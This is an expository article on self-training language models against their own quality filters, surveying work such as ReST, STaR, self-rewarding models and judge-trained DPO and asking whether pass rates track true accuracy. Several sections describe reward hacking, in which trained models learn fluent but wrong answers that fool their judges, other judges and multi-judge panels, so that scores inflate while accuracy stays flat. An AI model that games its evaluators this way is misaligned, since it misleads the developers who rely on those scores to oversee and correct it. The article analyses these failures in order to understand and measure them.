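# Do a self-trained model's scores on its own quality filter track real quality?

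## How a model is trained on outputs that pass its own filter

Self-training is a way of improving a language model with text that the model itself has produced. The developer has the model answer a large set of prompts, scores the answers with an automatic procedure, discards those that score poorly and trains the model on the rest. The scoring procedure is the filter, and the score or pass rate it produces is the filter score. The developer wants to improve the true quality of the outputs, such as whether the sums are correct, whether the program does its job or whether a reader would prefer the translation. The filter score is often close to true quality, but nothing in the procedure forces it to stay close, because the training acts only on the score.

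Developers accept the risk because text that people write or grade by hand is expensive and slow to collect. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe good human data as a bottleneck, especially for hard problems that need experts. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to judge answers about images, add that human preference labels go out of date as models improve. A filter that takes little computation can also produce large gains. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete small video games from one-paragraph briefs. They ran each game once in the game engine and kept it for training only if it started without an error. On types of game that the model had never trained on, the share that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds.

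### One generation

A generation is one full round of producing outputs, filtering them and training on what is left. ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about as plain a version as exists:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. Some randomness in the sampling makes the solutions differ.
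2. The filter gives each solution a 1 or a 0. A mathematics solution gets 1 if its final answer matches the known one, a program if it passes a set of test cases.
3. Solutions with a 0 drop out. At most ten per problem go into the training set, since otherwise the easy problems, which the model solves nearly every time, would crowd out the hard ones.
4. The developer trains the model on this set.
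5. The newly trained model writes the next batch of solutions, and the round starts again.

ReST-EM always restarts the training in step 4 from the original model, to limit how far the model drifts. So only the data passes from one generation to the next, including any outputs the filter accepted by mistake.

Fine-tuning, one of two common ways to do step 4, adjusts the model's parameters to make the kept outputs more probable. It maximises the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where x is the prompt, y is the output, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that output, and r is the filter's score. If r is 0 or 1, rejected outputs add nothing to this average, so the model learns nothing about what was wrong with them. Wrong answers that score 1 are reinforced in the same way as right ones.

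Preference training also uses the rejected outputs. Each training example pairs a high-scoring output with a low-scoring one for the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method of this kind. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that tries to repair a reported bug, runs the tests and revises its patch. The developer later collects the successful and failed attempts and trains the agent on the contrast between them. With this kind of training, filter errors can teach the model to avoid good outputs that failed the filter as well as to imitate bad ones that passed.

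Reinforcement learning does the same thing continuously. Instead of building a large data set with a frozen copy of the model, the developer scores a small batch, updates the model at once and draws the next batch from the updated model. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) spells out one such update, with a method called GRPO. The model attempts each task four times, and a separate checking program gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The attempt's "advantage" is then

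advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, so the update makes the successful output more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are identical and the group provides no signal about which outputs to favor. The update also includes a small penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the one it started with.

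These variants differ in selection pressure, meaning how strongly the training favours high-scoring outputs. Keeping only the best of 32 candidates applies much more selection pressure than keeping every candidate that scores above a low threshold.

### STaR and ReST

The idea of training a model on its own labels dates back to the 1960s. For reasoning in language models, the usual starting point is *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning wherever the final answer was correct, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process until the results stopped improving. The model could not learn from the questions it failed this way, so they gave it the correct answers to those questions as hints, asked for reasoning that led to them, and trained it on the result as if there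 had been no hints. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

Zelikman and colleagues state that STaR assumes reasoning that leads to a right answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. This is reasonable, but the filter checks only the final answer. When Singh and colleagues tried STaR's method of giving the model the correct answer as a hint, their preliminary experiments produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps.

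*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to machine translation, a task with no single right answer. Its filter was a reward model, a separate network trained on human ratings to score translations. A "Grow" step samples translations from the current model. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises each time, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a German–English benchmark, the average score rose from 70.9 out of 100 under ordinary training to 77.8 with one Grow step and 83.1 with two.

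Human raters preferred the output of every ReST variant to the output of ordinary training, so the gains were real. But the raters ranked the variants differently than the reward model did. Human scores were highest after a single Grow step, even though the reward model's scores kept rising with more steps. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on.

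### What can serve as a filter

Filters differ most in where their information comes from. An exact answer check, as in STaR, compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so their information comes from the tests and from executing the program. Both checks use information from outside the model, and both are practical on a large scale. *K2-Think* (2025), for example, reports reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable outcomes, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and tables.

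A learned reward model also uses outside information, but only once, when it is trained on human ratings. After that it is fixed, and it predicts how those people would have rated an output. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains translation models against a learned quality score of this kind. It adds separate checks on output language and word alignment because using the score alone can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score in ways that don't improve the translation.

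Other filters use nothing beyond what is already in the model:

- The model can act as its own judge, grading its answers on request, as in the self-rewarding models of Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.
- It can answer the same question many times, with the most frequent answer counting as right, which is the majority vote behind *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023).
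- Its own confidence can be the score, as in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025), where training favours the lines of reasoning in which the model is most confident.

A judge model from another developer is partly independent of the model it grades. It was trained on different data and may miss different errors, but without a reference answer or a tool, it has no more access to the facts than the model it grades.

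Checks that use outside information can still give wrong verdicts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes tasks that no AI agent seemed able to solve because the reference solution and the checking program shared a mistake that made every correct answer fail. Unit tests more often make the opposite error, passing wrong programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) examined 257 programming problems and found that the original tests passed 8.27% of wrong programs on average. Adding automatically generated tests reduced this to 2.11% but caused some correct programs to be rejected.

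### What a pass rate measures

Three rates describe how a pass-or-fail filter behaves. The pass rate is the share of all outputs that it accepts. The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If a is the share of outputs that really are good, then

pass rate = a × true-positive rate + (1 − a) × false-positive rate.

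*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a separate paper by the video-game study's first author, uses this decomposition to analyse judges. The developer normally observes only the left-hand side.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its filter accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter accepts 540 of the 600 right ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The pass rate is 66%, and 82% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the model learns to make its wrong answers look better, so the filter accepts 60% of them, and nothing else changes. The filter now accepts 240 wrong answers. The model's score on its own filter, the pass rate, rises to 78%, but the share of right answers in the training data falls to 69%.

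A pass rate of 78% could also come from real improvement. If the filter had kept its original error rates and the model had improved to answering correctly 80% of the time, the pass rate would be the same, and 92% of the kept answers would be right.

| | Answers that are right | False-positive rate | Pass rate | Right among those kept | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 66% | 82% | +6 points |
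| Wrong answers pass more easily | 60% | 60% | 78% | 69% | +18 points |
| The model improves | 80% | 30% | 78% | 92% | −2 points |

The last column is the filter score minus true quality, on the same scale. Proxy drift is the growth of this gap from one generation to the next, and it is 12 points in the second row. The starting gap is small partly by luck, because the 60 right answers that the filter rejects offset half of the 120 wrong ones it accepts. Nobody can tell the second row from the third by the pass rate alone. Telling them apart requires a held-out check, which is a test of true quality that neither the model nor the filter has access to or trains on.

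In a test on programming problems, Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of kept programs at 1,300 and varied only the share that was correct. The trained model gained 7.39 percentage points on new problems when all the programs were correct and 3.59 when half were. If the gain were also proportional to the share correct in the example, the fall from 82% to 69% under the worse filter would reduce the gain from a round of training by about 15%. A developer watching the pass rate would mistake this loss for progress.

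When right answers are rare, a much larger share of the answers the filter accepts are wrong. If a model is right 5% of the time, the original filter accepts 33% of its answers, and only 14% of those are right. *NOVA* (2026) derives the general version for systems that search for new knowledge: as valid new finds become scarcer, even a small false-positive rate is enough for invalid ones to dominate what the filter accepts. Zhou and colleagues had an extreme case among their video games. A lenient check, which tested only whether the engine could open and close the project, accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of them started without errors.

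Measured error rates vary widely between filters. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports a hand audit of a judge that screens synthetic training images. Of 140 candidates, 109 were good and 31 bad. The judge kept 99 of the good images and 1 of the bad ones, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Its pass rate of 71% was lower than the true share of good images, 78%. By contrast, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) includes a model that was right on 41.4% of questions but passed 71.5% of its own answers. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 60% and a true-positive rate of about 88%, very close to the rates of the worsened filter in the example. Judges seem more likely to pass a wrong answer than to reject a right one. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, 60–65% of errors were wrong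 answers that the judge passed.

All of these describe a filter at one moment, but self-training keeps changing the outputs the filter scores, in whatever direction raises the score. The question is whether true quality rises with the filter score over several generations.

One view is that the score is a good enough guide because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, notes that self-evaluation pipelines rely on this assumption. Zhou disagrees, arguing that a judge without a reference answer can only score how plausible an answer looks, so training against it teaches the model to persuade. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, argue that the answer depends on where the signal comes from, and that a loop can improve a model about as far as outside evidence,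 such as a proof checker or a program that runs, keeps correcting it.

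## The view that the filter is a good enough guide to quality

A filter can overstate quality and still be worth training on. In the earlier worked example, the worsened filter gave a pass rate 18 points too high. But 69% of the answers it passed were right, compared with 60% of all the model's answers, so a model that learns to imitate them should improve. The best defence of self-judged training is that the score doesn't have to be accurate, as long as high-scoring outputs remain better, on average, than low-scoring ones for the few rounds that training lasts.

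There are two reasons to expect a self-trained model's scores on its own filter to track real quality. Models may be better at checking answers than at producing them, and they may already be capable of good answers that they rarely give.

### The generation-verification gap

A finished sudoku is quick to check and slow to solve. If a model's other tasks are like this, the model can rank its outputs better than it can write them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. Write J(f) for the average true quality of what a model f produces. The model scores each output y to a prompt x, and a rule turns the score into a weight w(y), which for a pass-or-fail filter is 1 or 0. Filtering replaces the model's output distribution f(y | x) with

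f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(y),

and the generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average true quality:

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

With a pass-or-fail filter, f_w is simply the distribution of the outputs that pass. On a single prompt that the model answers correctly with probability a, the definition works out to

gap = a · (1 − a) · (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / pass rate.

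For the worsened filter, which passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the gap is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.78, or about 9 points. The gap is positive whenever the filter passes right answers more often than wrong ones, even if the pass rate is highly inflated. It is zero if the model always gets the prompt right or always gets it wrong, because there is then no mix of right and wrong answers to filter.

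So far only the data has improved, and training has to carry the improvement over to the model. If the trained model's average quality comes within ε of the quality of the data it imitates, then

J(next model) − J(current model) ≥ gap − ε.

The case for trusting the filter rests mainly on this inequality, which does not include the amount by which the score exceeds true quality. But every quantity it does include depends on true quality, so a developer still needs an outside check to find out whether the gap is positive.

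Song and colleagues could make this check because they used problems with known answers. They had each model, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, write 128 answers per question and grade its own work. On school and competition mathematics, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap whenever they wrote out their reasoning before grading. The smallest models mostly had none. With some grading methods, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement rose steadily with the computing power used for pretraining. That trend is encouraging for the view because it suggests that self-judging will help more as models get larger.

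The gaps were modest, though. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, they ranged from 2.1 to 2.5 points across three ways of grading and reached 3.7 when an answer had to pass all three. The ranking carried some information, but the grades themselves were close to useless as estimates of quality because the most common grade for every model was 10 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Checking was also not easier than answering on every task. On trivia questions, the same Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers improved them by less than one point. A model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest models gained a lot from filtering (Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points), but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Checking a sudoku is easy in theory, but the smaller model apparently couldn't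 do it. The computational difficulty of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether filtering will help a particular model.

On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Once the gap is smaller than ε, the inequality no longer rules out a decline in quality. It therefore doesn't quite support treating this as a natural stopping point, as a defender of the view might, where the filter no longer helps but does little damage.

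### Sharpening what the model already half knows

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) try to explain how a model can improve when nothing enters the loop from outside. They argue that training creates no new information but makes existing information easier to reach. A language model can quickly compute the probability it assigns to any complete response. Finding the most probable response is much harder, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the number of possible responses is enormous. So the model may rate a response very highly and still rarely produce it.

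They call the remedy sharpening: training that shifts probability onto the responses the model itself scores highest. In their theory the score is the log-probability of the whole response, log p(y | x). If reinforcement learning maximises this score with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With β = 1, the formula squares them, and after rescaling they become 47%, 26% and 26%. With β = 1/4, it raises them to the fifth power, which gives 68%, 16% and 16% after rescaling. In this second case, the model's confidence rises by the same amount whichever response is right, but accuracy on this prompt rises from 40% to 68% if the first is right and falls from 30% to 16% if one of the others is.

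The case for the filter therefore depends on whether the most probable response tends to be right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tacitly assume this, and they have some evidence for it. When the small model Phi-3.5-Mini attempted competition mathematics, its correct solutions were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding, the usual method of taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning on the picked responses also improved performance in the cases they tried, so a model can benefit without generating 50 samples for every question.

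They also show how much a model must half know for this to work. Their measure is coverage,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x),

where y* is the model's most probable response. If the model gives y* one time in 20 on every prompt, C is 20. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples needs N on the order of C/ε to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts (a different ε from the one above). For methods that draw the same number of samples for every prompt, they prove that the total must grow in proportion to C in the worst case. A model that produces its best answer once in a million attempts is thus out of reach for ordinary filtering, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes do better.

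### Models that grade themselves

ReST-EM is a common early example of a filtered loop that worked. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the model's filtered solutions worked better than fine-tuning on human-written ones. But ReST-EM filters with known answers and test cases, so the result is good evidence for training on selected outputs but not evidence about a model's own judgement.

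Yuan and colleagues removed the outside check by having the model grade its own answers. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. This model then wrote four answers to each of a set of new prompts and graded each answer out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and usefulness. It graded every answer three times, and the scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became a pair for DPO training. They count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data, so only two involve self-judging. The second model trained on 3,964 pairs graded by the first, and the third on 6,942 pairs graded by the second.

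| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Score on school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the first model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

In direct comparisons, the second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The second row of the table matters most for this view because it shows that the model also became a slightly better judge, even though it saw no further grading examples. The filter therefore improved along with the outputs it graded. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model which follows instructions better also grades better, because grading is itself a kind of instruction following.

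However, the improvement in judging was small. Human-ranked grading examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began, and two rounds of self-judging added three more points. The win rates are harder to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge and the answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favor longer answers. People also preferred the later models by growing margins in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but the raters were the researchers. On school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, the score fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues had not expected gains there because their training prompts contained little mathematics, and they left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup.

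In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, generate and solve 9,000 practice integration problems, while an unchanged copy of the model marked each solution right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The trained model scored 43% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, just ahead of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so a one-point lead means little. The improvement from training, which they report as 8%, is more convincing, because people marked the final solutions by hand and discounted gains that came only from better formatting.

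In another run, GPT-4o judged a model that was better than GPT-4o at these problems. That model's score rose from 50% to 67%. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a judge that could recognise solutions it couldn't reliably produce.

The judge's errors didn't prevent learning either. On a set of easier integrals, it passed about 10% of bad solutions and failed about 10% of good ones. The model kept improving, although the share of bad solutions the judge passed gradually rose. How much error a self-training loop can tolerate seems to depend on details such as the wording of the judge's instructions. Simonds and colleagues tried four wordings on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the most explicit wording, the model gained about 20%, as much as it did with an exact checker. With the other three, it found ways to get wrong answers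 accepted, and its real performance suffered while its score rose.

### What "Why Self-Rewarding Works" proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theorem to explain results like those of Yuan and colleagues. In each round of their loop, the model draws n pairs of responses, scores each response by its own current log-probability, and trains on the differences in a DPO-like way. After T rounds, the theorem covers the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this share is at most

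1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ].

Here κ₀ is the coverage measure C for the starting model. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ measures the smallest margin between that response and the next most likely one. The proof also assumes that the class of models contains the ideal result of each update. More data shrinks the whole bound, and more rounds make the second term in the brackets vanish exponentially fast. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds let a model recover from a poor start.

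But the theorem concerns only confidence, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer on every prompt still satisfies the bound. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The choice of reward makes this unavoidable, because raising probabilities to a power, as in the example with three responses, never changes their order. Ideal training therefore ends with the model certain of whichever response it favoured at the start, and its accuracy in the limit is the share of prompts on which that response was already right.

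Log-probability is also a different filter from the one Yuan and colleagues used. Their model graded answers against written criteria, and an improbable answer can still earn full marks. Fu and colleagues defend using log-probability by citing work in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That is a reason to think confidence tracks correctness on those tasks, but the theorem neither assumes nor proves this link.

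Even the claim about poor starts is weaker than it looks. Because c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is never larger than the first, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. A very poor start would make c tiny and the bound large, however long the loop ran.

Self-judging is easier to defend when the answers a model rates highest are mostly right, because sharpening then makes the model give those answers more reliably. Experiments are needed to determine whether they are mostly right.

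### What else changes while accuracy rises

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, studied how this kind of training affects a model's other abilities. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for up to five rounds on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They kept or rejected outputs by comparing them with known answers, so the results can't be explained by a judge wrongly accepting bad outputs. Single-attempt accuracy mostly rose, then levelled off after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B, for example, gained 11 points on school mathematics and reached 72.8% with a mixture of fine-tuning and DPO.

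A later model solved some problems that the first model had failed. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the first model solved nearly all of them too. Training had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. The general-knowledge questions are weak evidence for this, because they are multiple choice and 64 guesses will usually include the right answer.

The outputs also became less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per problem and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations they used. All three measures fell from round to round, for both right and wrong answers.

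The last test measured how well models trained on school mathematics transferred to harder algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Repeated fine-tuning and the mixture of fine-tuning and DPO both lowered overall accuracy, while DPO alone raised it. But the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened under all three methods, and the gain from DPO came from the easier problems.

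The first of these results does not count against the view. Sharpening is meant to make a model give on its first attempt an answer it could previously give in one of 64 attempts, which helps someone who asks a question only once.

Lost variety is a bigger problem for this view, because the next round of training depends on varied answers. In the formula for the gap, the factor a · (1 − a) shrinks as a model's answers to a prompt converge, whether on the right answer or a wrong one. Song and colleagues saw the same loss of variety when models judged their own answers. Over the rounds, the chance of at least one right answer rose for a few attempts but fell for many attempts. They suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

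A defender can answer the transfer result by arguing that true quality depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is only a model that does school mathematics, the filter measured the right thing and the training worked. A developer who wants a generally better reasoner would need a different filter, even if this one measured school mathematics perfectly.

### Where judging is no easier than producing

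Mathematics suits this view because a wrong step is often visible. A research proposal is harder to judge, because a reader must guess whether work that nobody has done yet would be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on this kind of judgment. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The model being tested has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

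The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The human figure was 77%, which Baig and colleagues calculated by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. The models near chance included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues place at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI has evidently not brought similar progress in this kind of judgement.

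Some replies concern the test itself. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Expert opinion is also an unreliable standard, because before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argues that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest, but the other models didn't consistently improve.

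Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. But a self-training filter normally compares answers to the same prompt, so this result is only limited support for relying on one. The models did worse on same-prompt pairs, partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

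The better reply is that a filter can be less accurate than an expert and still improve quality, though more slowly. Suppose half of a model's proposals are good and the filter picks one from each random pair. If it picks correctly in 60% of the pairs with one good and one bad proposal, the share of good proposals rises from 50% to 55%. An expert who picked correctly in 77% of those pairs would raise it to 63.5%.

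This reply holds only if the judge is better than chance on the task. The 92 pairs are also the clear cases, and a real loop would have to rank many proposals that are much closer in quality. A developer could measure the judge against expert opinion on a small sample before training and use self-judging only where the gap is positive. That is easy for mathematics, but for research proposals it took ten researchers, several rounds of scoring and discussion, and a filter that discarded most of their judgements. Without such a check, a judge slightly worse than chance would make the proposals worse with every round while the scores it gave them went up.

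## The view that training against a judge teaches the model to persuade it

Self-judging can help only while the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Zhou argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training against a judge gradually removes this advantage. A judge that sees a question and a finished answer, but no reference answer, can score only how correct the answer looks. Training therefore rewards an answer with a hard-to-notice mistake as much as a correct one.

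Zhou's formal version gives every answer a plausibility s and assumes that the judge's probability of accepting it, q(s), never falls as s rises. At the start, right answers are more plausible on average, so the judge's true-positive rate is higher than its false-positive rate. Training then favours plausible answers whether or not they are right. Once wrong answers are plausible enough for q(s) to be close to 1, the judge accepts nearly everything, the two rates meet and the generation-verification gap falls to zero. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

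### Zhou's self-training loop

Zhou tested the argument on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with whole-number answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a pass. It had no answer key, and its instructions were to grade strictly and "solve the problem independently". When a question had both a passing and a failing answer, the two formed a pair for DPO training. Each run went through this process twice.

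To measure true quality, Zhou checked the model's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the known answers, which neither the model nor the judge ever saw. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

At the start, 20% of answers were right and 72% were accepted, so at most 28% of the accepted answers could have been right. That is still above 20%, so by the reasoning behind the first view, the model should have improved slightly, but it didn't. By the end, at most 21% of the accepted answers were right, and another round of filtering would have selected answers almost no better than those the model already produced.

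### How far the score can exceed accuracy

The size of the gap follows from the formula for the pass rate. Write a for accuracy and call the share of right answers that the judge rejects its false-negative rate, which is 1 minus the true-positive rate. Then

gap = pass rate − a

= a · (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − a) · false-positive rate − a

= (1 − a) · false-positive rate − a · false-negative rate.

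The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the right ones it rejects. The first can't exceed 1 − a, and the second can only reduce the total, so

gap ≤ 1 − a.

In Zhou's main experiment the gap grew from 52 to 74 points, and the bound was 80. The judge must therefore have been accepting at least 93% of wrong answers by the end of training. It had accepted at least 65% of them before training began, so training exploited a weakness the judge already had.

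The bound follows from arithmetic and holds for any pass-or-fail filter. It shows which models are at risk. If a model is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 5 points even if the judge accepts every error, so a small gap is weak evidence of a good judge when the model is accurate. If a model is usually wrong, the gap can be very large. Zhou's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had gaps of 53 to 64 points after training, or 76% to 93% of the maximum possible at each model's accuracy.

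### What happens with a perfect reward

To test whether training itself caused the inflation, whatever the reward, Zhou repeated the loop but replaced the judge's verdict with an exact comparison to the known answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and Zhou concluded that the inflation came from optimising against the judge.

If a perfect reward adds only 3 points in the same control, the model had little chance of becoming more accurate in this setup, so its flat accuracy under the judge is not very surprising. The experiment shows what a model learns when persuading the judge is much easier than getting better at the task, but it doesn't show that the model would learn to persuade if both were feasible.

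*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Wang used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to write full worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The reward was based on how strongly a separate, unchanging judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether the final answer was correct. With known answers as the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points on held-out problems. With a judge as the reward, none of the 12 model-judge pairs gained more than 4 points on average at any stage, although the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it.

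So the 1.5-billion-parameter model could have improved, but training against the judges mostly did not improve it. The contrast is not large, however, because the uncertainty range for the 5.4-point gain is 1.3 to 9.6, and one judge-trained combination gained 3.7 points before its accuracy fell. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, even the known answers gave no clear gain, which is the same weakness as in Zhou's experiment.

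The judges differed a great deal in how badly they failed. For the smaller model, which began with an accuracy of 33%, Wang found:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
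| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Training against the weakest judge made the model much worse at mathematics. Training against the strongest did not, though that judge still ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of about the same size from different families differed widely. A judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones before training was a better predictor than size. Its rank correlation with how completely the model came to fool the judge was −0.69.

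The errors that got through were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. One problem asked how many pictures three children had drawn in total. The solution correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28 but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge gave it 0.82 out of 1.

These results also give some support to the first view. Accuracy hardly changed when Wang measured it by always choosing the most probable next token. But the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller model and 23 for the larger one in the first 50 training steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge. The samples had become more like the answer that was already most probable under the model. This is the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, and it happened in the same runs that made the judge less reliable. A developer who measured only sampled accuracy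 early in the run would have seen a real gain and might have expected it to continue.

### Errors that convince other judges

Judges that were not used in training also accepted many of the trained model's wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not merely found quirks of its own judge. In Zhou's tests with judges from other model families, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%. Qwen3 14B, more than three times the size of the model that wrote the answers, accepted 77%. Training a Qwen model against a Llama judge still left a gap of 40 points.

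This weakens some of the evidence for the first view. The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues improved mainly according to GPT-4's judgments, and an outside judge can share the training judge's bias.

Requiring several judges to agree did little to keep out wrong answers. Zhou passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. The panel still let through 55% of wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65% on average. In that best run, Llama, the strictest of the three judges, let through 57% on its own, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only about two percentage points.

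Zhou's model of plausibility predicts this. If all the judges respond to the same quality s, they tend to be wrong about the same answers. Averaged over wrong answers,

average of [q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ average of q₁(s) · average of q₂(s) · average of q₃(s),

because the three acceptance probabilities rise and fall together. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. Three judges with unrelated errors would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73%, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. Majority voting or any other rule under which more approvals can only help an answer has the same problem.

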